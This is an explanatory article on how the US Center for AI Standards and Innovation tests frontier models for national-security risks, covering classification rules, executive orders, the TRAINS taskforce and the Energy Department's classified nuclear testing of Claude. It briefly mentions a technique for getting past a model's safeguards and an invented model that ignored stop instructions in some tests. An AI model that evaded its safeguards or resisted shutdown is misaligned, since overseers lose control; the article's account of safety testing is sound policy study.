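# National-security handling of frontier AI data by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

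## What are CAISI, frontier AI data and classification?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests the most capable AI models for dangers to national security, such as help with hacking or with making biological and chemical weapons. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before releasing them to the public.

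This testing produces information that somebody may want to keep secret, such as what a model can do in the wrong hands, how a company built it, and how quickly the company is progressing. Since 2024, defence and intelligence agencies have become more closely involved in the testing, some of which takes place in classified settings, and the government now publishes less of what it finds.

### Three names and no power to compel

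The Biden administration set up the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it became CAISI in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", though the office stayed inside NIST and kept testing for national-security risks. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, not only machines smarter than people, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

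The latest renaming barely changed the office's duties. The list on its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is also to assess foreign models, look for backdoors in them, and work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

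CAISI has a mandate to lead unclassified tests, which can still concern national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adds that the agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce of government experts that CAISI convenes. Presumably CAISI leads the unclassified work and another agency leads the classified work, but the announcement doesn't specify this.

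Developers take part voluntarily and can decline to hand over a model. CAISI cannot block a release, and, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, nobody at the developers or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it. Congress has not written the office's duties into law, so an administration can redirect it by announcement. Its parent department, Commerce, does have binding powers, and in 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days before the models went offline, and in Transformer's account its findings had little influence on what happened.

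The office is also small. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer puts it at roughly $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and estimates British funding at almost six times that. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If so, the people who run CAISI's tests may no longer decide what it publishes.

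### What a developer may hand over

At a workshop in May 2026, the slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separated two things that people often run together. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after something has gone wrong. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, with no accident needed to set it off. CAISI's agreements belong mainly to the second kind. A developer might share:

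1. Access to the model itself. Evaluators set it tasks and record what it does. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
2. Versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have helped. With the safeguards off, evaluators can measure the underlying ability.
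3. Test results, including the developer's own.
4. Security details, such as how the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or which tricks have got past its safeguards.
5. AI acceleration data, meaning measurements of how much AI speeds up or automates AI research and development.

NIST has confirmed that developers provide model access and frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards. Its announcement otherwise refers only to "information-sharing" in general. The entries on security details and acceleration data therefore describe what a company could share and are not evidence that any company has shared it.

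Suppose a developer gives two matched teams of engineers the same twenty experiments. The team using the company's newest internal model finishes in five days, and the team working without it takes fifteen. That threefold speed-up is an example of AI acceleration data. Other examples are the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without help and the amount of the company's new code that a model wrote. Each figure measures only part of AI's effect on the pace of progress. Engineers who run experiments three times as fast do not necessarily make AI progress three times as fast, because they may still have to wait for computer chips, long training runs, or a good idea.

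Some people nevertheless want a government to hold such figures because of a possible feedback loop. If AI does a growing share of AI research, better models speed up the research, which in turn produces better models, and progress could soon become very rapid. Outsiders can test only what a company has released, so they would find out months after the company's staff, who would see their own research speeding up. Acceleration data may therefore be the earliest sign available, and it would give a government time to prepare. The same data would also show if the loop turned out to be weak.

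The case for keeping the figures secret begins with their value to other people. A competitor could learn from them who is ahead, and a foreign government could learn whether a developer's internal tools were worth stealing.

### How classification works

Classification is the formal system the US government uses to mark information as too dangerous to release. Congress has legislated on parts of it, but presidents have mostly decided by executive order who may classify information, which levels exist, who gets access and how information is declassified, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. President Obama signed the current order, number 13526, in December 2009, and its text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office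 that supervises the system, confirmed in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still defines the rules.

The order has three classification levels, based on the harm to national security that an unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause": damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the harm. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and if the significant doubt is about whether to classify at all, the official must leave the information unclassified.

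Few people may make that first decision. The order reserves it for the president and vice president, for agency heads and others whom the president designates, and for officials who hold the authority by written delegation. Their decision must also meet several legal tests, one of which is that the government owns, produced or controls the information. People need no special authority to apply a marking afterwards, either by carrying it over from classified material they summarise or extract, or by following a classification guide, which is a set of written instructions on what to keep secret in a given subject. An analyst writing up a model test could therefore produce a page marked Secret without having personally judged that disclosing anything on it would do harm.

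Classification has a time limit, at least formally. The classifying official sets a date or event for declassification. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the limit is ten years, which the official can extend to twenty-five. There are exceptions for a few subjects, such as the identity of human spies. Ten years is a long time in AI, and CAISI has existed, under three names, for only about three years.

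A person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (what people usually call having a security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need-to-know". The order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific information to carry out or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function.

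A clearance alone therefore does not give someone access to classified information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarines is not entitled to see a classified model evaluation. A university statistician who wants to check the evaluators' calculations has an even weaker case, because satisfying scientific curiosity is not a governmental function. The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers and some former senior officials, but it has no similar waiver for scientists who want to verify a current result.

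### Classified, confidential or merely withheld

People often call all unpublished government information "secret", but it can be unpublished for quite different reasons. Imagine that CAISI and a military laboratory test an unreleased model called Heron, made by a developer called Northmoor. Both names are invented. The report has three paragraphs:

> 1\. (Secret) With its safeguards removed, Heron found and exploited a flaw in software that naval supply ships use. The flaw has not been fixed.
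>
> 2\. (Unclassified, company confidential) Northmoor's engineers finish a standard set of research experiments three times as fast with Heron as without it.
>
> 3\. (Unclassified) In nine of forty tests, Heron did not follow an instruction to stop. The evaluators recommend more testing before release.

The naval flaw is classified because an authorised official has decided that disclosing it would do serious damage, and that damage is easy to describe. Only cleared people with a need to know may read that paragraph, and anyone who leaks it could lose their job and clearance and be prosecuted. The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not, so the marking on the naval flaw does not make the other two paragraphs classified.

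Northmoor's speed-up is confidential business information. It is confidential because the company keeps it private and shared it on that basis, not because an official judged that its release would harm the nation. Two laws govern whether the government can disclose it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as business or financial information that an outside party supplied and that is privileged or confidential. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes how a 2019 Supreme Court decision overturned more than forty years of precedent on what "confidential" means in that exemption. The Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, is a criminal statute that applies to officials. *Protection Of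 Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, includes trade secrets, processes and operations among the forbidden disclosures. Neither law prevents Northmoor from publishing the figure itself.

The word "confidential" is easy to misread. "Confidential" with a capital letter is the lowest level of classification, but "confidential business information" describes unclassified material. The two protections can overlap, since nothing in the executive order limits the protection that other laws give. A trade secret that the government classified and later declassified would still be a trade secret.

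If CAISI decides not to publish the nine failed stop tests, they are merely withheld. Nobody has identified any damage to national security, and the result contains nothing about how Northmoor built its model. Northmoor might argue that a failure rate is commercial information too, and real cases are not always as clear as this invented one. Officials can withhold such a result by doing nothing, and a new director could release it without declassifying anything. Someone who requests it under FOIA should receive it unless the government can justify withholding it under an exemption.

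Several recent disputes about openness concern information that appears to be withheld in this sense. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Neither Transformer nor ABC News gives classification as the reason. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August under Executive Order 14409, the president's June 2026 order on frontier models.

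NIST was still issuing CAISI guidance in December 2026, including a draft on how to evaluate "SI-driven uplift" that is open for public comment until February 2027. ABC News's description of the office as having stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. However, findings about particular American models have become scarce, and an outsider would need them to judge whether the testing works.

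Northmoor's threefold speed-up is the hardest of the three cases. As company information, it is already closed to the public, but Northmoor is free to publish it or show it to an outside expert. If an official found legal grounds to mark it Secret, a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the government's copy would face guarded networks and cleared staff, though Northmoor's own copy might be no harder to reach than before. The marking would also keep the figure from the statistician who might have noticed that the two teams of engineers were badly matched. Courts and congressional staff would have to follow the rules for classified material, and the public would not learn that the figure existed. Whom would classification protect such data from, and how much oversight would the country lose in exchange?

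## How did testing frontier AI become a national-security task?

### The duty to report

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, but the government's first attempt to learn about frontier models was compulsory. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave the Department of Commerce ninety days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, large and potentially dangerous models. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described as a 73-year-old national security law, so frontier AI was legally a defence matter from the beginning.

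Companies had to tell the government, on a continuing basis:

1. what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
3. how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about the results.

NIST had to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software to influence real or virtual events, or could copy and spread itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

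The duty initially covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model could still help someone design a pathogen. The duty also covered computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had a fast enough internal network. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the general training threshold.

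Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

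In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, proposed turning the reporting duty into a regulation, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would have had to notify the government every quarter. The bureau argued that the information would help ensure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse, all of which it considered essential to national defence. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents.

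President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked more than seventy measures and gave no reason specific to AI. Its opening section is mostly about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. Six months later, the administration criticised Biden's order in its AI Action Plan, saying it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". By that explanation, the administration objected at least partly to the regulation that might have followed the reporting duty.

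### What the October 2024 memorandum assigned to whom

Trump's first-day order left National Security Memorandum 25 in force. Biden had signed it on 24 October 2024, and it set out who in government should test frontier models and for what. Executive Order 14110 had required the memorandum, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind, but the formal replacement for this one came only in June 2026. Its division of labour therefore appears to have remained official policy for about nineteen months, through the change of president and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. That June, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological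 mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, and other agencies to build up "complementary voluntary classified testing" in their own fields.

| Subject of the test | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
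|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | Roadmap and pilot project first |
| System autonomy | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |
| Automated development of other dangerous models | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |
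| Civil rights, privacy, bias and free expression | AI Safety Institute, "as appropriate" | No agency named |

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. It had to work through its AI Security Center and coordinate with the institute.

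The Department of Energy's instructions were more detailed, probably because it oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and already held the relevant secrets. Its National Nuclear Security Administration was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used classified threat information. It would need automated evaluations, an interface for human red teams, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model securely into a government facility. The memorandum called for an initial evaluation within thirty days of a frontier model's arrival. Testers were to try the model roughly as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training that might bring out abilities the original version didn't show).

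Plans for classified biological and chemical tests were less settled. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap, and Energy was to set up a pilot project. The roadmap had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking a classified test of a model's weapons knowledge for a weapons programme.

Some of this testing needed secrecy because a company can't easily check its model's answers against secret information it isn't allowed to see. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025) warned that information about chemical and biological risks may be closely guarded, and that developers may lack both the expertise and access to people who have it. It suggested that government agencies study sensitive misuse risks in classified settings.

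The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to attempt preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, provided that companies cooperated. The tests were to cover a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, to help with biological or chemical weapons, to act maliciously on its own, and to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". "Such capabilities" refers to the dangerous abilities listed before it, so an evaluator would be testing whether one hazardous model could produce another. The wording does not clearly cover measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research.

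Under the Biden administration's memorandum, the findings would already have stayed mostly inside the government, with the White House as their main reader. The institute was to give feedback to the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer concerned. It was also to report to the president at least once a year on its findings, any fixes it thought necessary, and the quality of the testing methods. Energy was to send the president a similar annual assessment of nuclear risks. Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within thirty days, subject to the rules on classified information. These provisions did not require the institute to publish its results.

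### TRAINS

With the work spread over several departments, somebody had to coordinate it. On 20 November 2024, four weeks after the memorandum, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, or TRAINS, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute was to chair it. Its first members were:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI;
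- the Department of Energy, which brought in ten national laboratories;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

NIST said the purpose was to maintain American leadership in AI and prevent adversaries from misusing American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added that safe AI was "a public safety and national security imperative" as well as an economic one. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier and intended to repeal Biden's AI order. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubt about whether the institute would survive. A testing programme that involved the Pentagon and the nuclear laboratories may have seemed easier to defend to a new administration, though neither NIST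 nor Raimondo gave that as a reason.

The taskforce was to cover radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The last two do not appear in the memorandum's instructions to the institute on testing. NIST did not mention system autonomy or the automated development of models, which the memorandum included, but the announcement ended its list with "and more", so TRAINS may study them too.

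The ten laboratories were Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons, so some of their staff can recognise a dangerously accurate answer that an ordinary evaluator would miss. All taskforce members were to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, and work together to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), assess national-security risks and run red-team exercises.

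At least one laboratory expected to work with models directly, as well as give advice. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory appointed two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment and work out what risks, "if any", the models posed to the public (PNNL, 2024). Hodas hoped the work would show which safeguards new models needed.

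By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST added that figure to its original announcement without naming the new agencies. The size of the increase depends on whether the NSA is counted separately from the Department of Defense, to which it belongs. The announcement's subtitle in 2024 listed them as two of six bodies.

Very little is public about what TRAINS has produced. In May 2026, NIST mentioned regular feedback from its members, which suggests that the group is active and has some influence on the testing. However, the more than forty evaluations that NIST announced at the same time were CAISI's, and NIST did not say how many involved TRAINS members, which models the members saw, or whether their feedback changed anything. NIST's updated page about the taskforce mentions no completed benchmark, risk assessment or red-team exercise. The results may be classified,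 TRAINS may mostly comment on tests that CAISI would have run anyway, or it may be doing very little.

### A new name and a shorter list of risks

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025, he kept the unclassified national-security tests that the memorandum had assigned to it. The Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The priorities no longer included system autonomy, which had been listed with those three in 2024, or civil rights, privacy and bias. The words "such as" allow CAISI to test for other dangers, but "demonstrable", which the department did not define, favours harms that an evaluator can already show over harms that more capable models might cause later.

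Lutnick also told CAISI to compare American and foreign systems, track international competition, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, work that had little to do with safety in the older sense. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and he wanted CAISI to help them while keeping commercial AI secure.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends actions for federal agencies and is not law. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, together with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan's reason for testing American models is that the United States is ahead, so dangers that appear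 in its models probably show what its adversaries will soon have. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed this part of the plan as one of its most promising.

Other instructions had CAISI work more closely with the defence and intelligence agencies. The plan named it as a partner in collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which was unusual work for an office inside a measurement laboratory. Under the plan, CAISI would also help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, contribute to technical standards for high-security data centres, and advise the Director of National Intelligence on a standard for trustworthy AI in the intelligence agencies.

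Some concerns from the Biden years survived in a different form. The 2024 memorandum had listed harm to freedom of expression among the civil-liberties risks the institute might test for. The Action Plan called for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Worries about losing control of AI also returned as a research problem. The plan proposed a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would lead with CAISI's help. The stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake, especially in defence.

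Other subjects disappeared. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations using AI. Neither Lutnick's list nor the plan asked CAISI to test American models for discrimination or threats to privacy. Neither listed the automated development of dangerous models for evaluation, although an evaluator could still study it as part of a cyber test.

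### Was security always the core of the work?

Close observers disagreed about how much the office had changed. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* called the renaming a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from a vision of AI governance centered on long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to one centered on innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated the day after Lutnick's announcement, said more cautiously that the focus "appears to be shifting" from safety to security.

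The evidence suggests that the testing programme itself changed little when Trump succeeded Biden. The 2023 reporting duty rested on a defence statute and covered red-team results on weapons, hacking and self-replication. The memorandum set deadlines for cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical work but none for civil-rights tests, although it gave the institute 180 days to issue guidance that would also cover harassment and impersonation. The Biden administration also brought in the NSA and the nuclear laboratories, created TRAINS and addressed the main reports to the president. Taken alone, the weapons and cyber tests of July 2025 show no clear break from those of November 2024.

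Carvao's reading fits the wider policy better. The eight guiding principles of Executive Order 14110 covered workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy as well as security. The institute's draft guidance of January 2025 dealt mainly with weapons and cyberattacks but also treated sexual abuse imagery as a misuse risk. Within five months the administration had revoked the order and given the office a task list that mentioned none of these wider harms. It is fair to call that displacement, though the institute had never been the government's main body for work on civil rights or employment.

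The disagreement is hardest to settle over system autonomy. Almost anyone would consider a model that escapes human control, or builds other dangerous models without help, a national-security problem, and the Biden administration treated it as one in both 2023 and 2024. A shift from softer concerns to security therefore can't explain why the 2025 list omits autonomy. More likely, officials doubted that the danger was "demonstrable" yet, though neither Lutnick nor the Action Plan said so.

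Both readings also omit the loss of the government's power to demand information, which probably affected what it knew more than the renaming did. In 2024, a company that crossed the computing threshold was supposed to report its training plans and red-team results whether or not it agreed with the government's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three developers, renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but the developers' participation was voluntary. A month later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that some of the new order's tasks resembled those in the order he had revoked. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the new order as a sign that the administration was moving away from its initial, relatively hands-off approach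 to developers. Early access to developers' models nevertheless remained voluntary.

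## What happens when a model is tested in a classified setting?

An evaluation of an AI model counts as classified if its questions, its setting or its results are secret. Nobody appears to have published a full account of such a test on a frontier model. The best-documented case is the Department of Energy's nuclear-risk testing of Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic has described in outline. NIST's announcements, CAISI's published reports and press coverage describe some of the other steps, and the rest must be inferred.

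### The agreement

CAISI can't force a developer to hand over a model, so an evaluation starts with the developer's consent. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said these were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). At least five developers were therefore taking part.

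NIST summarised the agreements without giving their text, and an outsider can't tell from the summary how long the government may keep a model, who owns the results, or whether a developer can object to publication. According to NIST, the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which means the parties have provided for such tests, but not necessarily that any have happened. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* made the stronger claim that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST's wording is the better evidence. NIST didn't say how many of the more than forty completed evaluations used classified questions or facilities, so that count doesn't show whether any classified tests have taken place.

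The announcement was taken down within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on 11 May that the Commerce Department's link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to remove the page but not why. The Next Web saw the removal as part of a fight between the Commerce Department, security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release, and aides who opposed regulation. That is plausible, but an unexplained order is weak evidence for any particular motive.

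Deleting the page did not make its contents classified, and news outlets had already reported the main terms. The testing evidently continued, since Anthropic described new CAISI tests of its models' safeguards at the end of June.

### Which version of the model, and for how long

Developers rarely disclose how much time government evaluators get. One exception is the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report issued with the model in late 2025. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, to test whether the model could suggest accurate biological protocols and come up with new ideas for biological threats.

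Anthropic promised more in June 2026, after export controls had led it to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for more than two weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to giving "designated government partners" expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic would also let the partners test the model's safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, and set aside computing power for government research. These commitments are voluntary and do not specify how many days of early access the partners would get or which agencies count as partners.

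Evaluators also need the right version of the model. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that inspect what users ask and what the model answers. A developer can switch the filters off, but removing the trained refusals requires a different version of the model, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

CAISI described its setup precisely in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model. For comparison, CAISI also tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ran all three with their filters off but their trained refusals in place, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Anthropic used helpful-only versions for some of its weapons tests of Opus 4.5, and CAISI may get such versions for other tests. In its accounts of the nuclear tests, Anthropic has not specified which version the Energy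 Department received.

To find out whether the safeguards work, evaluators need to test the model with all of them switched on. CAISI did this with Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers have only Anthropic's account of that verdict, which doesn't include the attacks CAISI tried or how often they succeeded.

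### Why the questions may be secret

The questions used to test a model reveal some of what the tester knows. Suppose a weapons designer asks a model which of two materials works better in a certain component. From the question alone, an outsider could learn that the component exists and that the choice of material matters. The answer key reveals more. The model might guess the right material from public papers, but its developer would have no way of knowing that the guess was right unless the designer marked it correct, which would disclose the secret.

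Even a list of scores for each question can leak information in this way. The developer, or anyone who stole the list, could compare it with the model's answers to see which ones the government had confirmed. This is presumably why the Energy Department gives Anthropic so little detail, although neither has published a sample question that would show how sensitive the material is.

Cyber tests raise the same problem when they involve unfixed flaws, or the methods and targets of live operations. CAISI could publish scores on ExploitBench, a public test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, because it uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and its patch, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. An intelligence agency would want to know how a model performs against unpatched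 systems, and publishing that test could help attackers find the flaws.

Biden's 2024 memorandum gave the NSA the job of building classified cyber tests, and the agency now plays a key part in the government's voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating, so even the list of models being tested may be unavailable.

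Not every question about a dangerous subject is secret, however. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out that much of the science behind the first nuclear weapons is eighty years old, and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. Evaluators can test a model's grasp of that older science in the open. They need secrecy to test whether a model can use public facts to work out information that is still secret. Some evaluation work in chemistry is also public. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

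Some question sets are private to keep their answers out of models' training data, not to protect national security. A model trained on a benchmark's answers can score well by remembering them. CAISI keeps its programming test PortBench private and describes it as "uncontaminated". It tests whether a model can rewrite small programs in a different programming language, which is not a sensitive task. In the terms used earlier, PortBench is withheld but not classified.

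### The Energy Department's nuclear tests

Anthropic relies on the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks instead of doing so itself. Their partnership began in early 2024, months before Biden's memorandum. Anthropic has given both February and April as the starting month.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming successive Claude models in what Anthropic's 2025 account of the work calls "a secure environment". According to Briefly, this was a Top Secret cloud run by Amazon Web Services on servers that the Energy Department already had. The secure facility was therefore at least partly a set of isolated computers, and the testers may not have had to bring the model to a weapons laboratory. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the partnership aimed to find ways to deploy Claude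 safely in top-secret environments. That suggests the testing had a second purpose, since an agency that wants to use Claude for its own secret work would also need to know how the model behaves there.

Most likely, Anthropic supplies a copy of the model, cleared specialists question it and judge the answers against what they know, and the transcripts stay in the secure system. Only the red-teaming, the classified setting and the limits on what information can leave it are documented. Anthropic hasn't said how many questions are asked, how the answers are scored, or what score would lead NNSA to consider a model dangerous.

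The write-up is the least visible step. NNSA would need a separate version of any classified report for Anthropic, and the system card for Opus 4.5 confirms that some such version exists. According to the card, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the evaluations.

Anthropic has to decide whether to release the model, but it can't fully examine the evidence on one of the gravest risks. If NNSA tells the company that a model scored worse than the last one, its engineers may not learn which answers caused the concern, which makes the fault hard to fix.

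### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

Anthropic and NNSA found a partial way round this. Together with the Energy Department's national laboratories, they built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They worked in five steps:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
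2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. NNSA supplied some example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier on the basis of NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

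The artificial prompts helped both sides, because NNSA couldn't hand over classified material and Anthropic needed to protect its users' conversations. NNSA could say whether an invented conversation was dangerous without explaining the physics behind that judgment. Anthropic says its team could receive the list of indicators but doesn't say the list was unclassified, so other people may still not be allowed to see it.

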